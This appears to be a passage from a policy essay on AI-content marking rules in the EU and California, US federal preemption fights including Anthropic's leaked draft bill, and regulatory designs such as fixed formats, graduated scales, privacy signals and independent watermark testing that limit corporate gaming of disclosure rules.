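Companies had been asking for more time, though mostly for other parts of the Act. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the French AI developer Mistral, signed an open letter calling for a two-year pause. They were mainly concerned about the duties on high-risk systems and general-purpose models, so the letter is weak evidence that they caused the delay for marks. Technology trade associations also lobbied for postponement.

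Some delay was reasonable, because the code that explains how to mark content appeared on 10 June 2026, only 53 days before the duty began. But the delay covered nearly all the popular generators, so during those four months the duty had little force where most people would have noticed it. Asking for a pause is poor evidence that a company plans to evade a rule. Mistral later signed the part of the code that commits providers to marking their output.

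California had postponed its own law from January to August 2026, partly to match the EU's date and partly to give companies time, according to Piedmont Exedra's *California begins enforcing new transparency rules for AI-generated online content* (2026). The chairs of the group that drafted the EU code's marking rules, in turn, credited California's Act with helping them to define those rules, as quoted in *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), from Senator Josh Becker's office. The two governments brought their rules closer together while each kept its own.

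### Federal attempts to displace state AI laws

Since 2025, Republican leaders and much of the AI industry have sought preemption, in which federal rules displace state ones. In March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state AI laws. That August, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour a single national framework. Anthropic took the other side, giving $20 million in early 2026 to a group that backs candidates who favour AI regulation.

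The first attempt in Congress was a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, with no federal standard to replace them. The Senate removed it from a budget bill in July 2025 by 99 votes to 1. Republicans were circulating similar language that November (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), but it didn't pass either.

President Trump then issued an executive order on 11 December 2025. The order told the attorney general to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws, and it cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome" national standard. In July the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, sought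 comments on a statement that federal law already overrides parts of laws like Colorado's AI Act. The privacy group EPIC replied that neither the president nor the commission has the power to displace state law. None of these steps is a statute, and by the end of November no court had ruled on the theory.

xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a law based mainly on notices. EPIC said the replacement dropped many safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may have contributed to the change, but they can't fully explain it, because Colorado's own politicians and businesses had been trying to soften the Act since it passed.

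The leading bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. A draft in June would have blocked state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The bill they introduced would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reports. That would affect California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act much more than the laws on marking images, which probably fall outside these areas.

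On 19 November Trahan called for "floor preemption" instead, which would let states keep any rule that protects people more than the federal one does. Suppose Congress gave developers 15 days to report a serious incident. Under a floor, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline, while a ceiling would give developers there the full 15 days. A floor wouldn't give companies the uniformity they ask for, since they would still have to follow stricter state rules, but it would stop them from using federal law to escape those rules.

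Congress is unlikely to settle this soon. Bullis (2026) reported in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* that it had dozens of AI bills before it in September. Any that haven't passed by 3 January will lapse. Democrats will then control both chambers, and in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the midterm elections to make a federal standard more likely without ending the differences between states.

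### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. This surprised many people, because the company had publicly opposed the ten-year ban and endorsed SB 53. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a bill under which registered evaluators, whom the AI companies could pay, would assess the most advanced models and report imminent dangers to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The bill would also override some state AI laws.

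Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that Anthropic's draft bill fell well short of the main alternative, the FRONTIER Act, and might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now. Anthropic replied that it had openly promoted the draft's proposals since June. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that policymakers had asked to see them in legal language and that the draft left out some of what the company wanted. The company also conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thought that Cimino had answered particular complaints but missed the main one.

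On 7 December Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he hadn't read the text and that his team had gone beyond its task (EconoTimes, *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*, 2026). That may be true, but it doesn't explain why the drafters included a clause overriding state laws. Anthropic would benefit from such a clause as much as any rival. The drafters may also have been trying to write something a Republican Congress might pass. The rewritten clause will be better evidence of what the company wants than either side's account of the first one.

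### The case for one rule

Differences between rules burden small companies most. Suppose that checking a new marking law and adjusting the product costs €50,000 per jurisdiction. For ten jurisdictions, that is €500,000, or 5% of annual revenue for a company that earns €10 million and 0.005% for one that earns €10 billion. A large company can therefore afford to comply with many different rules, and may even benefit if the expense drives out smaller competitors. Cost is a more convincing explanation for a start-up's request for a single rule than for Google's.

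The public also benefits from a single rule. American nutrition panels look the same in every state because the 1990 Act that required them also displaced state versions, so shoppers only have to learn to read one. AI labels are much less uniform. A viewer may see the EU's icon, a platform's caption and a Chinese generator's watermark and not know whether they mean the same thing. Common formats matter even more for hidden marks. Instagram, for example, missed valid marks from OpenAI and Google that other networks could read.

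A single rule doesn't have to be weak, and the nutrition panel was stricter than the voluntary system it replaced. But it may take state laws to prompt a national rule. Most large food companies resisted any compulsory label for genetic engineering until Vermont's labelling law was about to take effect, and Congress had shown little interest in requiring one. If Congress had barred states from requiring labels in 2015, as the House voted to do, there would probably be no compulsory federal label today.

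## Which rule designs leave less room for gaming?

A government can make a disclosure rule harder to game without making it stricter by taking away decisions that the company would otherwise make in its own favour. Each design that does this prevents one kind of gaming but tends to make another possible.

### Fixed units and formats

Before the United States standardised serving sizes, some soft drink makers called their drinks "low in sodium" by counting half a 12-ounce can as a serving, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Industry Wary of FDA Proposal on Food Labels*. From 1994, the FDA set reference amounts, the quantities people usually eat at one sitting, for 139 categories of food and tied claims such as "low sodium" to them, so a company could no longer earn the claim by shrinking the serving.

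A fixed unit goes out of date unless somebody updates it. The FDA based its first reference amounts mainly on surveys from 1977–78 and 1987–88, and manufacturers used them for more than 20 years while portions grew. In Food Safety News' *CSPI Says Serving Sizes Mislead Consumers* (2011), the Center for Science in the Public Interest, a campaign group, said that 64% of Americans ate a whole can of soup at one sitting, which gave them 2,390 milligrams of sodium when the label listed 790 per serving. The group also complained that cooking sprays, which are mostly fat, could declare zero fat because a serving was a fraction of a second's spray.

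The FDA revised its serving-size rules in 2016. According to FDA's *Food Labeling* (2016), it generally changed a reference amount if the median portion had changed by at least 25%. The reference amount for ice cream rose from half a cup to two-thirds of a cup, and the amount for yogurt fell from 8 ounces to 6, according to FDA's *Food Serving Sizes Get Reality Check*. Before the revision, the maker of a 15-ounce drink could label it as one serving or two, but any container holding less than twice the reference amount now counts as one.

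Packages that hold two to three times the reference amount must show a second column of figures for the whole container. A pint of ice cream holds exactly three servings, so it needs the second column, but a slightly larger tub doesn't. A manufacturer that dislikes the column therefore has a small reason to sell a bigger tub. Companies can also lobby over the serving size, and the FDA says manufacturers have asked it to change the serving sizes of various foods.

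It is uncertain how much the revision helped shoppers. The FDA estimated that this rule and a companion rule would have yearly benefits of $0.2 billion to $5 billion and yearly costs of $0.2 billion to $0.8 billion. There is better evidence from AI that fixed formats draw out information, since OpenAI told the EU much more about its training data on a form with boxes than it told California in free text. The choice of unit also matters for marking AI output. If a provider could count each paragraph of a chatbot's answer as a separate text, few answers would reach the EU code's 200-token minimum for watermarking.

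### Graduated scales

Companies bunch just past a cut-off because the small improvement that gets them over it earns the whole reward. A graduated scale gives a small reward for every improvement, wherever the company starts.

To compare a cut-off with a scale, suppose that removing *x* grams of sugar from 100 grams of cereal costs the manufacturer 0.15*x*² cents, which fits the estimates from Chile. Under a cut-off at 22.5 grams, avoiding the warning label is worth 2.4 cents. Under a scale, the label shows the exact amount of sugar, and each gram removed brings in 0.6 cents of extra sales. The company then removes two grams, because removing a third would cost more than 0.6 cents.

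| Sugar before (g) | Sugar removed under the cut-off (g) | Sugar removed under the scale (g) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 2 |
| 23.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 26 | 3.5 | 2 |
| 35 | 0 | 2 |

Makers remove 8 grams in total under the scale and 4.5 under the cut-off. For a cereal at 22.6 grams, removing the last tenth of a gram is worth 2.4 cents under the cut-off but 0.06 cents under the scale, so the scale gives makers no special reason to stop at 22.5. The cut-off leads to larger reductions only for cereals between two and four grams over the limit, because their makers have to remove more to meet it than they would under the scale.

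The example assumes that shoppers notice a single gram, and they may not. The American nutrition panel is a scale of this kind, and the nutritional quality of labelled brands fell after the panel became compulsory. Letters and stars are easier to read, but a label with five grades has four cut-offs, and companies still gain from crossing each one, though less than they would with a single cut-off.

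A scale also works only if someone can measure what it grades. Altay and Gilardi found that readers did not penalise headlines when they knew that AI had only polished the text, so grades such as "AI-edited" and "AI-written" would tell readers more than a single label. But publishers would gain by claiming the lighter grade, and no laboratory could check the claim. For AI rules, removing a cut-off altogether is often easier. California did this when it dropped the million-user threshold for generators, so a company no longer gains by reporting 990,000 users. The threshold of two million users for platforms remains.

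### A signal the user sets once

Cookie banners let websites control how hard it was to refuse. Global Privacy Control (GPC) removes that control because a person turns it on once, in a browser or an add-on, and the browser then sends a short signal with every request. Under California's privacy law, covered businesses must treat the signal as an instruction not to sell or share that person's data.

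Two signals that came before Global Privacy Control (GPC) failed. One let websites describe their data practices in a form that browsers could read, and the other, Do Not Track, relied on the industry to regulate itself. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) says both failed because, unlike GPC, they were not enforced.

More than half of the websites examined in one study didn't fully record opt-outs sent through Global Privacy Control, even though the law backs the signal. In *Websites' Global Privacy Control Compliance at Scale and over Time*, Hausladen, Wang and colleagues (2025) crawled 11,708 sites and examined those that appeared to sell or share data and also kept a machine-readable record of visitors' choices. The share that recorded the opt-out in every format they used was 44% in December 2023, 43% in February 2024 and 45% in April 2024.

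Aziz and Wilson (2026), in *One String to Rule Them All*, visited 7,896 popular sites from California in late 2025 and examined two advertising-industry codes that tell other companies whether a visitor has opted out. With GPC on, 46.6% of the sites using the older code and 47.2% of those using the newer one recorded the opt-out. An earlier study found 15% for the newer code in April 2024, so compliance may have improved, though the samples differ.

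The larger problem was that 82.7% of advertisers never received either code, according to Aziz and Wilson. Whichever way the crawler opted out, only 5% to 7% of sites stopped loading tracking pixels (tiny invisible images that report a visit), and 29% to 38% loaded as many as before or more. Some of this tracking may be lawful, because a site can keep sending data to a contractor that promises not to reuse it, and those contracts are private. An advertiser can also read the opt-out signal directly from the browser's request, and an outside crawler can't detect this.

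An audit by webXray, a firm run by a former Google privacy engineer, had harsher findings. The Markup's *Websites break California privacy law at ‘industrial scale,’ survey finds* (2026) reports that across more than 7,000 sites, Google kept tracking in 86% of cases despite an opt-out signal, Meta in 69% and Microsoft in 50%. Google said the audit misunderstood its products, and Microsoft said some of its cookies are needed for operations. Both objections are plausible for some cookies, since the presence of a cookie doesn't show how a company uses it. WebXray also has a stake in finding violations because it markets its tool to litigators, as Pixel Envy's *WebXRay Audit Finds Opt-Out Tracking Requests Are Not Honoured* points out.

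California's privacy agency, CalPrivacy, has become more aggressive. In November 2026 it fined FedEx $2.975 million, partly for failing to honour opt-out signals (CalPrivacy, *Federal Express to Change Practices and Pay Close to $3 Million Fine*, 2026). FedEx earns that much in less than 20 minutes. *CalPrivacy's Polaris Enforcement* (De La Torre, 2026) describes how the vehicle maker Polaris settled for $910,986 over ignoring opt-out signals and having a "Decline All" button that still triggered a Meta tracking pixel.

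Some of the fines came with orders that may matter more than the money. CalPrivacy's *Vehicle Rental Services Company Hertz to Pay $1.55 Million CCPA Fine* (2026) says Hertz must test its opt-outs every quarter on different browsers and devices and publish how many requests arrive by signal. The clothing company Filson must stop selling or sharing data from Californians' devices with advertising companies until it can certify that it complies. For a company that depends on targeted adverts, such a ban costs more than Filson's $217,987 fine.

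Few people can use the signal if their browser doesn't offer it. CalPrivacy's *California’s Opt Me Out Act* (2026) explains that the law requires every browser to offer it from 1 January 2027, on phones as well as computers. The setting must be "configurable by a consumer", in the words of the CalMatters digest, and browser makers aren't liable if a website ignores the signal, according to GovBuddy's *AB 566*. Google makes the most popular browser and earns most of its money from advertising, so it has a reason to make the setting no more prominent than the law demands. But regulators can inspect a handful of browsers far more easily than thousands of banners.

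Since January 2026, websites have had to confirm that they honoured the opt-out signal. Grigsby (2026), in *GPC Opt Out*, found that many consent banners confirm this so confusingly that he wondered whether the confusion was deliberate.

AI labels could work in a similar way. Because California's verification tools must work with other software, a browser add-on could check the pictures on a page and show its own label, whatever the social network displays. The add-on would need every provider's tool to be fast and reliable, but SB 1000, in the text CalMatters reproduces, lets providers limit access to prevent misuse.

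### Duties on the next company in the chain

California's 2024 law let an AI company put any hidden mark in its generator's output, as long as it offered a detector that could read the mark. Suppose a company invented its own secret pattern, put it in every image and posted a free detector on its website. When a user shared one of those images, the social network's software would look for standard marks, find none and show no label. The company would have complied with the law, but a viewer could learn that the image was AI-generated only by guessing which company had made it and visiting that company's website.

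On its own, the duty on platforms to read and display marks, which starts in January 2027, would have made this tactic more attractive. Suppose an image generator has a million subscribers who pay $10 a month, and 3% would leave if networks reliably labelled their pictures. The company would lose $300,000 a month in revenue if it used a standard mark, but nothing if it used a private one, because platforms can ignore marks that don't fit a common standard. The duty would have the opposite effect on a company that sells to news agencies, which want networks to show where a picture came from.

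SB 1000 closed the gap by requiring marks that follow a recognised industry standard or work with one. The penalty may be too low to deter the company in the example. If a court treated the private mark as a single continuing violation, $5,000 a day would come to about $150,000 a month, half what the company would save. Still, violations are easy to detect, since anyone can generate an image and check it. The savings also shrink as rivals adopt standard marks, because subscribers who dislike labels have fewer services to switch to.

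The law is weaker on customers who license a generator and remove its marks. A provider that learns of this must end the licence or warn the customer within 72 hours, but it has no duty to monitor or investigate, so it can avoid this obligation by not checking.

Platforms will still decide how prominent a label is. California's duty may already be having an effect, since Instagram's labelling improved sharply as the deadline approached. The AI Act has no equivalent duty, so Europeans will benefit mainly if platforms build one system for all users.

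### Interoperability and mutual recognition

By 2 February 2027, signatories of the EU's code must make watermark detection work across providers. The law firm Freshfields says that they can choose among four methods, which include:

- **A common access method:** software sends the file to a standard interface, which passes it to the right detector.
- **A signpost:** the content carries a public marker that says which detector to use but reveals no secret key.
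- **A shared detector:** a consortium runs one service for several providers.

These methods make it harder for a company to claim to use a watermark that nobody else can test. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026), small firms can rely on marks the model's developer has built in but remain responsible for complying. A company could still pick the method that works worst for its kind of content. For example, a screenshot would not keep a signpost stored in metadata.

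In 2025, the industry coalition C2PA opened a conformance programme for its signed metadata, Content Credentials. The programme assesses whether products write and read the metadata correctly and protect the signing keys, and it lists those that pass. Google's Pixel 10 phone reached the higher of its two security levels. The programme makes it harder for a company to advertise Content Credentials that other companies' software can't read or trust. It doesn't check whether a generator attaches them to all its output or whether a network shows them to viewers. The companies that steer C2PA also make many of the products it assesses, so a sceptic could see it as a certifier that sympathises with its applicants.

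Governments can go further and recognise one another's rules. Under mutual recognition, California and the EU would each accept images marked to the other's standard. Neither law provides for this. It would save companies money, but unless the two standards were about equally demanding, each company would follow the cheaper one in both places. Viewers in California could then lose the version number and date, or viewers in Europe could lose the second layer of marking.

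Financial regulators have tried a more cautious version, called substituted compliance. After the 2008 financial crisis, the United States wrote new rules for swaps, which are contracts to exchange payments linked to, for example, interest rates. The American regulator lets some foreign dealers follow their home rules instead, if it judges those rules comparable. In December 2013 it approved parts of the rules in six jurisdictions, including the EU and Japan.

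The model has several known weaknesses. Comparing two rulebooks is slow, and the EU and the United States needed about three years to agree on clearing houses, the firms that stand between the two sides of a trade. Comparing texts also reveals little about how strictly the other country enforces its rules. For AI marks, regulators could reduce this problem by testing what reaches viewers, for instance by uploading marked files in each other's territory and counting the labels that appear. Governments can also use recognition as leverage in other negotiations, as when the EU let its recognition of Swiss stock exchanges lapse in 2019 during a dispute over a wider treaty.

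### Independent testing

Most assurances about text watermarks come from the company that makes them, and outsiders can't check them. Delbianco and colleagues propose a certificate that would turn these assurances into claims that someone else could prove wrong. Before release, the provider would state:

- which versions of the model, the watermark and the detector it tested
- which languages, subjects and lengths of text the results cover, and how predictable the text was
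- whether the watermark made the writing worse
- how often the detector was right, wrong or undecided after each kind of editing
- how outsiders can get access to the detector, and when the provider will test it again

The certificate would also have to list the cases where the watermark doesn't work. Each time somebody checked a text, the detector would issue a signed report stating that the evidence supports the presence of the watermark, doesn't support it, or is inconclusive. The report could never give "the probability that AI wrote this", because a person may have edited the text, or another company's model may have written it.

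The certificate sets separate limits for the two kinds of error. In the researchers' simulation, the detector was allowed to wrongly find the watermark in up to 1% of unmarked texts and wrongly rule it out in up to 10% of marked ones. With one token in ten replaced, it found the watermark in only 24% of marked texts of 200 tokens, the length at which the EU code's duty begins, and was inconclusive on two-thirds of them. At 3,200 tokens, it found the watermark in 90%. The simulated watermark was simpler than a commercial one and the edits were random substitutions, so the exact figures won't carry over to Claude or ChatGPT.

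The simulation also showed how a provider could make a weak watermark look good. The provider could set its detector's thresholds using unedited text and not mention editing. When the researchers set thresholds this way and then replaced 15% of the tokens, the detector wrongly ruled out the watermark in 80% to nearly 100% of marked texts. A provider could hide just as much by not reporting how predictable the text was. With length and editing held equal, 5% of verdicts were inconclusive for varied text and 52% for predictable text.

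Delbianco and colleagues acknowledge that the certificate could create a perverse incentive. The EU code lets providers restrict access to text detectors that aren't yet reliable, so a provider could use poor published results to justify keeping the public out. A company that would rather avoid public detection therefore has little reason to improve its detector. Regulators could weaken this incentive by setting an end date for the restriction or requiring the results to improve each year.

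The other weakness is that companies control the testing. Signatories of the EU code commit to testing their own marks before release, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. Hiring an outside tester only partly solves this if the company chooses and pays the tester. Companies can sometimes withhold the results too, as some employers in New York did with hiring audits they disliked.

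An experiment with factories in Gujarat, India, suggests that audits are harder to game when companies don't choose or pay their auditors and some of the results are rechecked. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues reported in 2013 that auditors whom the factories chose and paid tended to record pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit, and the factories then cut their pollution. For watermarks, the EU's AI Office could choose the tester, the texts and the edits, and charge every provider the same fee.
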